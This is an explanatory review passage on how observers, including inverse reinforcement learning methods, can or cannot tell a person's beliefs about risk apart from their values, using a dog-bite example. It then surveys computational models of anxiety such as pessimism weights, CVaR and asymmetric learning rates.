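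Tennis has a scoreboard, but there is no comparable measure of how bad a dog bite is for a particular person. If the observer using this method sets the harm of a bite at 20 units for everyone and ignores fear, they correctly infer that A believes the chance of a bite is 1 in 10, but wrongly infer the same belief for B and a belief of 1 in 9.9 for C. A helper relying on these results would try to correct beliefs that B and C don't hold.

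### Watching people in two environments

Rawat and Rust also report a result that Cao and colleagues proved in 2021. If an observer watches a person in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, the observer can identify the person's rewards up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change anyone's choices.

The two walkers who behaved identically on the street where dogs keep to one side are an example. Reward shaping hid the difference between them. If Φ is the bonus attached to each state, shaping adds Φ(dog) − 0.9 × Φ(dog) to the reward for keeping on beside a dog, and Φ(dog) − 0.9 × Φ(clear) to the reward for crossing.

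Now suppose the dogs start following people across the street. Both actions then lead to another block with a dog, so shaping must add the same amount to both rewards. An alternative reward function can fit the behavior on both streets only if Φ(dog) equals Φ(clear), which amounts to adding a constant, so the observer can now tell the two walkers apart.

Newer work lets the observer choose the environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much information each available environment would provide about each part of the reward, given what the observer already knows. For instance, watching a person near a muzzled dog shows how much they want to avoid feeling afraid, but not how much they want to avoid being bitten. If no available environment provides information about some part of the reward, that part stays unknown however many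 demonstrations the observer collects.

This test can fail for anxious people because they may misjudge the risk in both environments. Suppose a second dog actually bites one passer-by in 500. If A exaggerates every risk a hundredfold, A will accept a detour of 2 units for the first dog and 4 for the second. An observer who assumes that A knows the true odds will infer that A considers a bite as bad as a detour of 2,000 units, which fits both choices perfectly. If A instead thinks every dog bites one passer-by in ten, A will accept 2 units in both cases, and the observer will conclude that A doesn't mind bites and is avoiding the feeling of fear. Depending on how A exaggerates the risk, the observer will mistake A for B or for someone very like C.

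Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, found a similar problem with discount factors. They studied people who share a reward function but give different weight to the future. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits or only one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. But in their experiments with more than two people, few sets of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so wrong assumptions tended to be detectable.

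Observing choices in more environments could expose a false belief in a similar way. If a dog really bites one passer-by in 50, A can't overestimate the risk a hundredfold, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A were certain of being bitten, A would accept a detour of only 20 units, whereas B would accept 40. Nobody would want to run that test, but it shows that observing choices across a range of risks is more informative than observing them at two similar risks.

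Some predictions are safe even when the explanation is unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take under any picture of the world that fits its past behavior, without trying to settle on one. Rawat and Rust report that economists have found important classes of predictions that hold for every reward that fits the behavior. In the padding example, any belief and bite cost that multiply to 2 will multiply to 0.2 once people wear the padding, so an observer can predict that A and B will both walk past without knowing which is which.

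### Asking for the probability

The observer could also ask people how likely they think a bite is. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that researchers should measure expectations this way, as probabilities, and combine the answers with data on choices. If A says one in ten, the observer can divide 2 by 0.1 and get the right bite cost of 20. But B and C will both say one in 1,000, so the observer still needs something like the muzzle to separate them.

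Stated probabilities have to be quite precise when the risk is small. If B rounds one in 1,000 up to 1 percent, the estimate of how much B dislikes being bitten falls from 2,000 units to 200. A more serious problem is that people may not act on the probability they give in an interview. A might sincerely say one in 1,000 in the interview but feel sure of being bitten when the dog gets up. An observer who trusts the interview answer will again mistake A for B. Researchers can ask during the encounter instead, as some do with phobia patients, but a frightened person's answer may partly reflect how bad the moment feels.

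The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin looked for choices that reveal a mistake without the need to question the person. Suppose someone sees a fair coin land tails five times, then prefers a bet that pays 10 dollars if the next toss is heads to one that pays 11 dollars if it is tails. If the person values money equally in both cases, only a false belief that heads is more likely can explain the choice.

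An observer could apply this to dogs by offering a choice between two tickets for the same prize. One pays if the dog bites the next passer-by, and the other pays with a known chance of 5 percent. A would choose the dog ticket, while B and C would choose the other. But this has the same problem as Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation, because money may be worth more or less after a bite. An anxious person might also refuse the dog ticket because betting on a bite feels horrible. The observer could use a dog in another city, where the outcome hardly matters to the person, but then the observer may learn little about the belief behind the detour.

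### Inferring beliefs and values together

Several algorithms are designed to estimate beliefs and values together from the same record of behavior. Evans and colleagues describe each possible person by a set of beliefs, a value for each outcome, a level of random noise and a way of discounting the future. Their program calculates how likely each combination in a grid would be to produce the observed behavior, then uses Bayes' rule to assign each combination a probability.

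One test used a character who walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. In three trips, the character went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A standard model infers a preference for donuts. A program that allowed for temptation, which makes a nearby donut look better than it did from a distance, gave a probability of 0.59 that the character really preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split.

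In another test, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, not knowing whether the character had accurate beliefs. For each of the two trips, the program's three leading explanations matched the people's, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both. The test used human judgments as the standard because the character had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority for further work.

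The program separates beliefs from values by assuming a prior, which is the probability it gives each combination before seeing any behavior. Evans and colleagues made all numbers within chosen limits equally likely. Suppose an observer does the same, ignores fear, and allows any believed chance of a bite from 0 to 1 and any bite cost from 0 to 2,000. If the observer knows that A accepts detours of up to 2 units, the observer will give a two-thirds probability that A believes the dog bites more than one passer-by in 100. Raising the upper limit on bite costs to 20,000 lowers that probability to one-half, and watching A for another year would not change either result.

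*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) found that beliefs and costs trade off in a simulation of an animal looking for food in two boxes. Food came and went at random, and colored cues were an unreliable sign of whether it was there. Pressing a button to open a box cost 0.3 of a food reward. The animal acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the boxes. For example, it believed that food appeared in one box at a rate of 0.2 per time step, when the true rate was 0.15.

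From 5,000 time steps of behavior, the method recovered the simulated animal's beliefs and preferences fairly well, but the estimates overstated both its hope of finding food and its reluctance to press the button. Because more hope increases pressing and more reluctance reduces it, the errors offset each other, and a second simulated animal built from the estimates behaved much like the original. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. The test was also easy for the method because, as the method assumed, the animal knew how the task worked and was wrong only about its numerical values.

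More detailed recordings of behavior can make it easier to separate beliefs from costs. Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalyzed experiments in which people followed a moving blob with a computer mouse. Someone who finds movement costly tends to lag behind the blob, while someone who wrongly expects it to keep moving in the same direction tends to overshoot.

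They checked the method by parameter recovery, simulating data with known parameters and testing whether the fitted model returned them. Across 200 sets of parameters, two minutes of simulated tracking were enough to estimate a person's uncertainty about the blob's position, with errors ranging from about 20 percent below the true value to 30 percent above it. In one of the real experiments, the model inferred that two of the three participants expected a kind of motion that the experimenters had not programmed. An observer gets much less data from a person who takes a detour. How someone slows down or turns while approaching a dog might contain similar clues, but the observer would need a tested model of which clues come from beliefs and which from costs.

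Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, split the problem into two stages. They first gave people tasks with known goals and looked for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make people's behavior nearly optimal. They could then use those beliefs to infer what people wanted in new tasks. The first stage needs more than one task, because any single action can be explained by a belief that it leads straight to the goal. Using tasks with different goals rules out that explanation, because the same beliefs have to account for a person's behavior in all of them.

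Twelve people tested the first stage by playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. The participants often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their play would have made more sense in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues then had the computer replace each person's commands with ones that would produce the result the person seemed to expect. With this help, participants crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

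This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which would also help someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know how the world works and still plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

In a separate simulation, they compared their two-stage method with an algorithm that learned beliefs and rewards together. The joint algorithm did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which they connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their method's advantage therefore comes mostly from knowing the goals, which is difficult when someone is anxious. An observer can ask someone to walk to a bench beside a dog, but the person will also want to avoid fear on the way. The method also assumes that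 beliefs stay the same throughout, which may not be true of someone who grows more certain of a bite with every step.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, used ratings of a robot's behavior instead of demonstrations. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may give a low rating to a safe plan, and a standard algorithm would conclude that the person dislikes the plan itself. Their method infers the person's preferences and beliefs about the robot together, starting from prior probabilities for both. They tested it in a simulation and with people whom the robot's appearance had misled, and report that it recovered the true preferences, which earlier methods could get completely wrong. But when several combinations of preferences and beliefs explain the ratings equally well, the choice between them again comes from the prior.

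In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) later confirmed that the underlying problem occurs with real people, whose feedback can reflect how they think the environment works as well as what they want.

### When a bias makes preferences clearer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make preferences easier to infer, as long as the observer models it correctly. Suppose two people would each lose 5 units of utility by taking a detour, but one would lose 20 units from a bite and the other 200. If both know that the direct route carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bite, they expect to lose 0.02 and 0.2 units by taking it. Both take it, so the observer can't tell them apart. If both exaggerate the danger a hundredfold, they expect to lose 2 and 20 units, and only the person who minds bites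 more takes the detour. An observer who knows about the exaggeration can then tell them apart.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. With records of 30 moves, seven of the eight biases, at their most helpful strength, made the true reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Other strengths often made inference worse. The most helpful bias was strong optimism, the opposite of what we would expect in anxious people.

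When the simulated people were biased but the observer treated them as rational apart from random slips, the inferred rewards could be less accurate than the observer's guess before seeing any behavior. The inferences were often much better when the observer assumed the right kind of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. These results all come from simulations, partly because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check the inferences against.

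An observer could try to learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people moving around small grids. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited and report that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network they used for planning, which was less reliable than exact calculation.

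The kind of bias also affects which interventions work. In Chan and colleagues' model of pessimism, people multiply the true probability of each outcome by *e*^(ω × value of the outcome), where ω is negative, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Worse outcomes therefore seem more likely just because they are worse. With ω at about −0.235, a bite with a value of −20 that happens once in 1,000 encounters seems to happen about once in ten, which is what A believes.

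If this is how A came to overrate the danger, the padding changes A's belief as well as the harm. A now believes that a bite, which does only 2 units of harm, happens about once in 600 encounters, so the longest detour A will accept falls from 2 units to about 0.003. B's falls to 0.2. The padding would then separate A from B after all if the observer offered a detour of, say, 0.1 units, which B would take and A would not.

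## How do computational models of anxiety divide beliefs from values?

A computational model of anxiety is a set of equations that predicts a person's choice in a given situation. Researchers fit a few adjustable numbers in the equations, called parameters, to each person's behavior. They give each parameter a name, such as pessimism or punishment sensitivity, that usually implies either a belief or a value. But a parameter can often be renamed without changing the equations, and then the behavior neither supports nor rules out the researchers' interpretation.

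### Expecting to fail later

A danger that people can still avoid later shouldn't trouble them much now. For example, pedestrians who can rely on traffic signals gain very little extra safety by staying indoors. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, suggest that anxious people still worry about such dangers because they expect their later attempts at avoidance to fail.

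In an ordinary Markov decision process, the worth of an action includes the worth of the best action available next. Zorowitz and colleagues replace the best next action with a mixture of the best and the worst:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [w × max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) × min Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the worth of action a in state s, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, with each state weighted by its probability p. People with w = 1 expect to choose the best action from then on, people with w = 0 expect to choose the worst, and people with intermediate values of w have expectations between these two.

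Suppose a lane has four gates and a dog at the far end. A walker can leave by any gate at no cost, but going on past the last gate means a certain bite, worth −10. Leaving out the discount factor, going on has these values:

| Where the walker is | Going on, w = 1 | Going on, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last gate | −10 | −10 |
| Third gate | 0 | −5 |
| Second gate | 0 | −2.5 |
| First gate | 0 | −1.25 |

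Going on from the third gate leads to the last gate, where the best choice is worth 0 and the worst is worth −10. If w is 1, only the best choice counts, so the danger at the last gate doesn't lower the value of going on from earlier gates. If w is 0.5, the two choices average to −5, which becomes the value of going on from the third gate. This value halves at each earlier gate, to −2.5 at the second and −1.25 at the first. A pessimistic walker with w at 0.5 would therefore refuse an offer of 1 unit to walk from the first gate to the second, because 1 − 1.25 is less than zero.

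The refusal is a mistake because, in the model, people actually pick the action they rate highest at each step. This walker would leave safely by the last gate if they got there. So w represents a false belief that people hold about their own future behavior.

Zorowitz and colleagues point out that the pessimism could be about something other than the walker's own judgment. A walker who trusts their judgment but expects each later gate to jam half the time arrives at the same −5, −2.5 and −1.25. A walker who can't tell how far along the lane they are, and assumes the worst, would also turn back early. These are all beliefs, but a therapist would treat them differently, by building the confidence of someone who expects to freeze at the last gate and by getting someone who expects it to jam to try the gates.

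The choices don't even show that w is a belief. A walker with no pessimism who finds it unpleasant to approach the dog could make the same choices. If this walker's fear amounts to 1.25 units on leaving the first gate, 2.5 on leaving the second and 5 on leaving the third, going on has the same values as in the right-hand column. It is plausible that fear would double like this as the dog gets closer. A locked fence just beyond the last gate would distinguish the two explanations, as the muzzle did for A and C. The pessimist would walk down the lane, while the other walker would still stay away, provided the fear doesn't fade once a bite is impossible.

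### What the pessimism model explains

Zorowitz and colleagues used the equation to simulate several laboratory tasks. In the balloon task, people earn money each time they pump up a balloon on a screen. They can stop and bank the money at any time, but they lose it if the balloon bursts first. Earlier studies had found that more anxious people stop sooner. When the researchers lowered w from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.2, the simulated players also stopped sooner. A pessimistic player stops early because they expect that, if they continue, they will fail to stop in time.

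Another task uses a decision tree, in which each choice leads to a gain or a loss and then to further choices. The best route sometimes starts with a big loss followed by a bigger gain, and people tend to avoid such routes. In some studies, people with more symptoms of anxiety or depression avoid them more. The usual explanation, called aversive pruning, is that people stop thinking about a route once they see a large loss on it. In Zorowitz and colleagues' model, people instead think the route through but expect to choose badly after the loss.

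Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of 70 leads to a choice between gaining 140 and losing 20, while another branch is worth 0. At w = 1, the first branch is worth −70 + 140, or 70. At w = 0.5, it is worth −70 + 60, or −10, so the pessimist turns it down. If the later loss of 20 becomes a gain of 20, the branch is worth 10 and the pessimist accepts it. Someone who had stopped thinking at the loss of 70 would not notice the improvement. Zorowitz and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind to test the two accounts against each other.

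Zorowitz and colleagues also apply the model to a task in which people collect tokens beside a sleeping predator and lose them all if it wakes. People slow down as they have more to lose, and more anxious people slow down more. Zorowitz and colleagues attribute this to pessimism about later choices, which lowers the value of approaching. Bach (2015), who ran the experiment, suggests in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* that more anxious people may start with different assumptions about how likely the threat is. Both explanations involve beliefs, either about one's own later choices or about the predator.

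The model may also help explain why avoidance persists. If people learn the values in the table by experience, those values can outlast the belief that produced them. Therapy might convince the walker that they will leave in time, which returns w to 1, but going on from the first gate would still have its learned value of −1.25 until new experience replaced it. A walker who always leaves at the first gate never gets that experience. The old learned value then keeps the walker away, rather than a belief about later failure or an unusual dislike of bites.

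The most distinctive prediction is that anxiety should bias choices only when later avoidance matters, because people have no future mistakes to expect if the consequences are immediate. Zorowitz and colleagues cite data from *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety* (Fung, Qi and colleagues, 2019), in which 27 people lay in a brain scanner and earned money for as long as they let a virtual predator approach. At some point the predator would speed up and attack. Anyone it caught got a mild electric shock and lost the money from that round. "Fast" predators attacked early, which forced a quick decision, while "slow" ones approached for longer before attacking.

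Anxiety made no detectable difference to when people fled from fast predators. With slow predators, people with more anxiety fled earlier, and each extra point on the anxiety questionnaire was associated with about a 5 percent higher chance of fleeing. The pessimism model predicts this pattern, since only a slow predator gives people time for a later decision they might get wrong.

But the result fits other explanations too. Fung and colleagues propose that anxiety affects the brain circuits for considered fear but not the separate circuits for immediate fear. People who especially dislike shocks would also flee early, and the slow predator gave them the most room to do so, although Fung and colleagues found that the wider range of escape distances with slow predators did not account for the result. The more anxious participants escaped slow predators more often and earned less money over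 the whole task, but giving up money to avoid shocks could be a mistake or a preference. The sample was also small, and one of the model's three creators had worked on the predator study, so the data were not a fresh test of the model.

A better test might use the free choice premium, which is people's usual preference for an option that lets them choose again later, even when the second choice can't improve their chances. Zorowitz and colleagues predict that this preference will be weaker, or even reversed, in anxious people, because they see another choice as another chance to go wrong. No shock or loss depends on whether the person takes the extra choice, so a strong dislike of harm would not obviously produce the same result.

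### Risk aversion that looks like pessimism

Other models leave people's beliefs accurate and change how they weigh the possible outcomes. Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan use a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Someone who follows it judges a choice by averaging only the worst fraction *k* of its possible outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. When *k* is 1, they average all the outcomes and are neutral about risk. As *k* approaches zero, they come to consider only the worst possible outcome.

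Suppose a person who takes an action has a 1 percent chance of losing 100 units and otherwise loses nothing. The expected value is −1. The worst 10 percent of outcomes average −10, because they include the 1 percent in which the person loses 100 and another 9 percent in which the person loses nothing. A risk-neutral person who believed the chance of harm was 10 percent would also expect −10. For a single harm whose probability *p* is no greater than *k*, CVaR, which averages the worst fraction *k* of outcomes, has the same effect as replacing *p* with *p* ÷ *k*.

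In the example of the dog beside the path, A believes the chance of a bite is one in ten, while B knows it is one in 1,000 but minds a bite 100 times as much as most people. A fourth person, D, knows the true odds and minds a bite the ordinary amount, 20 units, but averages only the worst 1 percent of outcomes. A tenth of those outcomes are bites, so walking past has a CVaR of −2. D will therefore accept a detour of up to 2 units, as A and B do, and an observer can't tell the three apart from the detours they accept.

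Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give the general result that the CVaR of any choice equals its ordinary expected value under the most pessimistic set of probabilities that makes no outcome more than 1 ÷ *k* times as likely as it really is. They prove the same for a series of steps, where the limit applies to the product of the exaggerations along a whole path. This kind of risk aversion is therefore equivalent to planning for the worst case within a limited amount of error in one's model of the world.

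Gagne and Dayan (2022) base an account of anxiety on CVaR in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*. According to a review by Mahajan and Seymour (2026), *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, the paper connects CVaR to pathological avoidance and treats worry as planning ahead that focuses mostly on the worst outcomes. An earlier conference paper, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020), attributes both to "individually exaggerated risk preferences" in its full title. Under that label, D has an unusual value and no false belief. D would need correcting if we called the same attitude a pessimistic belief, even though D's choice about the detour would not change.

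### What could break the equivalence

Changing the odds of a bite helps a little, because it can separate B from D. For a dog that bites one passer-by in 50, B would accept a detour of 40 units. D will accept only 20, because bites now fill the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so D treats a bite as certain. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) has a worked example of the same ceiling, in which averaging the worst 10 percent of outcomes turns a 10 percent chance into a certainty. But if A exaggerates every risk a hundredfold, up to certainty, A will also accept 20, and no change in the odds of a bite will tell that version of A apart from D.

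A and D behave differently when they would gain from a bite. If each is offered a ticket that pays a prize when the first dog bites the next passer-by, A will pay up to a tenth of the prize. D will pay nothing, because the ticket wins nothing in any of D's worst 1 percent of outcomes. The pessimistic probabilities in Chow and colleagues' result change with what the person stands to lose, whereas an ordinary belief about a dog stays the same whether a bite would win or lose the person money.

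This test has the same weakness as all bets, because money may be worth more or less to someone after a bite. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) calls the probabilities inferred from such prices "risk-neutral probabilities" to distinguish them from a person's true beliefs. A pessimist of the kind Chan and colleagues modeled, who sees better outcomes as less likely, would not pay much for the ticket either.

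An observer who sees a person make enough different choices may be able to measure their attitude to risk first and then their beliefs. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) shows how to do this for people who follow risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that allows them to give extra weight to bad outcomes. It extends a method that Frank Ramsey sketched for people who are neutral about risk in this sense. The observer has to assume that people follow the theory, and anxious people may not.

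*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018), an economics paper, shows how much depends on such assumptions. It studies people who start with one view of the world but plan for something worse in case that view is wrong. Even an observer who knows what these people value, how they discount the future and the gloomy probabilities they finally act on can't separate their starting beliefs from the pessimism they added. The CVaR model has a similar problem. Someone who acts as though the chance of a bite were one in ten could believe it is one in 1,000 and have a *k* of 0.01, or believe it is one in 20 and have a *k* of 0.5.

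### Risk over many steps

Most real avoidance involves several decisions, and *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways a person could apply CVaR to them. In the precommitted version, the person judges the whole sequence once, at the start, and sticks to that judgment. In the fixed version, they reassess all the remaining outcomes at every step. In the nested version, they work backward from the end, averaging only the worst outcomes at each step and carrying that average into the step before.

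The nested version can make a modest aversion to risk extreme. If each step carries a 5 percent chance of disaster and *k* is 0.1, a person acts as though the chance were 50 percent at every step. The true chance of getting through three steps safely is about 86 percent, but this person acts as though it were 12.5 percent. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme attitudes to risk may come from dividing a problem into many steps and judging each one unfavorably. If so, encouraging people to consider all the steps together should make them less cautious, even though their beliefs about the danger and their dislike of it would not have changed.

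In a simulated walk past a pit of lava, a walker using the precommitted version takes more risk early on and then keeps further from the pit near the end. By then it has avoided some of the bad outcomes it had allowed for, so it concentrates on the ones that remain. An observer could easily mistake this for a superstitious belief that luck is running out, but the walker's beliefs about the chance of falling in have not changed.

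CVaR also applies to the behavior that the pessimism model explains. Mahajan and Seymour report that Sui and colleagues have used it to model the balloon task, so people could stop early because they are averse to bad outcomes or because they distrust their later choices. They also describe a study of mice exploring an unfamiliar object, in which Shen and Dayan needed both a risk parameter and prior beliefs about hazards to account for the range from brave to timid animals. A model with both parts seems sensible for people too, but it brings back the problem of telling them apart.

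### Learning from good and bad outcomes

The models so far mostly describe people who have already formed their expectations. The standard learning model describes how they form them. After each encounter, people compare what happened with what they expected and move the expectation part of the way toward the outcome:

V(new) = V(old) + λ × [ρ × outcome − V(old)]

V is the expected value of an action, such as walking past the dog. The outcome is −1 for a bite and 0 for no bite. The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one encounter moves the expectation. The punishment sensitivity ρ sets how bad a bite feels. Some versions put ρ into the choice rule instead, where it serves the same purpose. People then choose between actions by applying the usual noisy rule to β × V, so a larger β makes their choices less random.

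Researchers usually treat the learning rate, λ, as part of how people form beliefs and the sensitivity, ρ, as part of what they value. They can't separate the two after a single bite, because the expectation moves from zero to −λ × ρ. A person with a learning rate of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 2 will then expect −0.4, and so will a person with a learning rate of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 1. After a second bite, the first person expects −0.72 and the second expects −0.64, and after many bites in a row their expectations approach −2 and −1. With a long enough record, researchers can therefore distinguish fast learning from strong dislike, which is an advantage over watching a person whose habits have settled.

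A second problem is that if a task involves only punishments, doubling the sensitivity ρ and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, so a person who minds harm more looks like one who chooses less randomly. Tasks that also offer rewards let researchers estimate how strongly harm influences choice relative to gain. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* estimates this with a reward-punishment sensitivity index, also estimates a separate learning rate for punishment, and finds that both are weakly related to the anxiety people feel during the task.

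Some versions have one learning rate for harm and another for safety. Suppose a dog snaps at people on 20 percent of encounters, and someone has a learning rate of 0.4 for a snap and 0.1 for an uneventful encounter. With a sensitivity of 1, their expectation settles at an average of −0.5, as though the dog snapped half the time. This looks like a clear case of a miscalibrated belief, and more experience will not correct it, because the person keeps learning more from each snap than from each uneventful encounter.

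But a person with equal learning rates and a sensitivity of 2.5 would settle at the same average. The observer could tell the two people apart by making the dog snap 80 percent of the time, which would move the first person's expectation to about −0.94 and the second's to −2. Their expectations would also fluctuate differently from one encounter to the next.

Researchers also disagree about what unequal learning rates mean. Yamamori and Robinson describe them as a bias toward learning from threat or from safety. Mahajan and Seymour report a brain-imaging study in which Niv and colleagues modeled risk aversion with unequal rates for good and bad surprises, which fitted people's choices better than a model with nonlinear utility. So the same pair of learning rates can represent a distorted belief in one study and an attitude to risk in another.

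The expectation V is also less like a belief than it may seem, because it combines how likely a threat is with how bad it would be. A high learning rate isn't necessarily an error, because the right rate depends on the environment. Yamamori and Robinson explain that people should learn quickly when the odds keep changing and slowly when the odds are stable but individual outcomes vary a lot. A person's learning rate may therefore reflect a belief about how changeable the environment is.

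A learning rate can also reflect other traits that the model leaves out. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, reanalyzed the choices of 792 people in a task where each option's chance of winning drifted. Suppose someone has chosen an option repeatedly and it stops winning. A person who dislikes uncertainty may stay with it for a while because they know even less about the alternative. In one simulation, a risk-neutral chooser switched on trial 10 and the most risk-averse one on trial 13. A model without a risk parameter can explain the delay only by slow learning or a habit of repeating choices.

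When Gagne and Dayan added CVaR, the model fitted about 40 percent of the participants better, many of them strongly averse to risk. It also estimated higher learning rates for the significantly risk-averse participants than the old model had. In a parameter recovery test, the estimated aversion to risk correlated at 0.71 with the true value, which Gagne and Dayan call moderately good. So a low learning rate in an ordinary analysis may show that a person dislikes uncertainty, even if their beliefs change as quickly as anyone else's. The participants were not patients, and the task involved no threat, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in research on anxiety.

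### Planning too much or leaving things out

All these models assume that people plan their actions based on whatever they believe and value. The psychologist Paul Sharp suggests that anxiety may change the planning itself. *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) singles out what Sharp calls meta-control (deciding when to start and stop planning) and task construal (deciding which parts of a situation to include in the plan).

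Sharp's *What if your worry problem is really a planning problem?* treats starting to plan as a decision with benefits and drawbacks. Someone who lies awake planning for a job interview months ahead may overestimate how much the planning will help, or underestimate how draining it will be. They stop when the plan seems good enough, but they may insist on a 95 percent chance of getting the job, which no plan can provide. Or they may imagine outcomes so terrible that no plan seems able to prevent them.

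Overrating the benefit of planning is a mistaken belief, and people could in principle discover that another hour didn't help. The cost of planning is harder to classify. If people don't mind lying awake, a low cost is accurate for them, but if they repeatedly fail to expect the next day's exhaustion, they have a false belief about planning. The demand for a 95 percent chance could be a high standard or a mistaken idea of what is achievable. A model that fits one number for "cost" and another for "threshold" can't distinguish between these possibilities.

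Task construal can produce avoidance without any view about odds or harm. Someone who once had a scare on the park path may simply leave the path out when planning later walks. *Anxiety is associated with biases in task generalization* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that anxious people may similarly drop an action from their later plans when it happens to coincide with a possible threat, though this needs confirming in larger samples. An observer who assumes that the walker compared the path with another route will infer that they strongly dislike the path or think it dangerous, when they may not have considered it at all.

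Some evidence suggests that worriers plan around threats that don't matter. Yamamori and Robinson describe a task in which people knew on each trial which of two tokens would count, the one that brought money or the one that brought a loss. When only the reward counted, people found it hard to ignore what they knew about the loss, and those who worried more found it harder. They had been told that the loss token was harmless on those trials, so an ordinary false belief about the danger doesn't obviously explain the result. Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* describes a related finding, that worriers begin planning around bad outcomes when doing so only hurts them.

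*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* found less support for the idea that anxious people value planning differently. It fitted a model with separate parameters for outcomes, for planning and for information that people couldn't use to improve their results. Neither bodily symptoms of anxiety nor negative mood had a significant link to the value of planning. People with more bodily symptoms valued the information more, while people with more negative mood valued it less, so a single anxiety score could have hidden both differences.

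The table gives the usual interpretation of each main parameter, another interpretation that can fit the same choices, and a change that could help distinguish the two.

| Parameter | Usual interpretation | Alternative | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism weight *w* (Zorowitz and colleagues) | A belief that one's later choices will fail | Fear that grows near the danger | Make the later danger impossible to reach |
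| Tail fraction *k* (Gagne and Dayan) | A value: aversion to the worst outcomes | A belief that exaggerates the chance of harm by 1 ÷ *k* | Offer a prize if the feared event happens |
| Separate learning rates for harm and safety | A source of distorted beliefs | A greater dislike of harm | Change how often harm occurs |
| Punishment sensitivity ρ | A value: how bad harm feels | Less random choice, if the task has only punishments | Add rewards to the task |
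| Threshold for a good enough plan (Sharp) | A standard the person wants to meet | A false belief about what planning can achieve | Show the person how little further planning helps |
| Options missing from the plan (Sharp) | Neither a belief about odds nor a value | A strong dislike of the missing option | Point the option out |

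## Do anxious people misjudge how likely harm is?

Several laboratory studies have found that more anxious people learn about danger differently from less anxious people, but the difference varies from study to study, and a series of eight experiments found no consistent difference. Most of this research measures how people change their expectations of harm, not whether those expectations are too high.

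In a typical task, a person repeatedly chooses between two pictures, one of which is more likely to bring a shock or a loss. Nobody tells the person the odds, and the odds may change without warning. Researchers use the choices to estimate the person's learning rate. They can also control how bad the harm is, for example by adjusting the shock until everyone rates it as about equally painful. When someone takes a detour around a dog, by contrast, we know neither how likely they think a bite is nor how bad they think it would be.

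### How fast should people learn?

Suppose a dog has snapped at a walker on about 20 percent of encounters, and today it snaps again. The walker's expectation rises to 24 percent with a learning rate of 0.05, or to 60 percent with a rate of 0.5. The lower figure is closer to the truth if the dog hasn't changed and today was bad luck, but the higher one is closer if the dog has fallen ill and now snaps most days.

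Noise, or stochasticity, is chance variation around fixed odds, while volatility is the rate at which the odds themselves change. A person should learn more slowly when noise is high and faster when volatility is high.

The best learning rate is easiest to calculate for a quantity that drifts. For example, a walker might use a dog's barking to estimate where it is lying behind a long fence. The dog moves a little each day, and the sound indicates its position with a slight error. If the movements and errors are both normally distributed, the best long-run learning rate *k* solves *k*² = (*v* ÷ *s*) × (1 − *k*), where *v* is the variance of the dog's daily movement and *s* is the variance of the error in the sound.

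| | Sound is typically off by 2 meters | Sound is typically off by 4 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Dog typically moves 1 meter a day | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Dog typically moves 2 meters a day | 0.62 | 0.39 |

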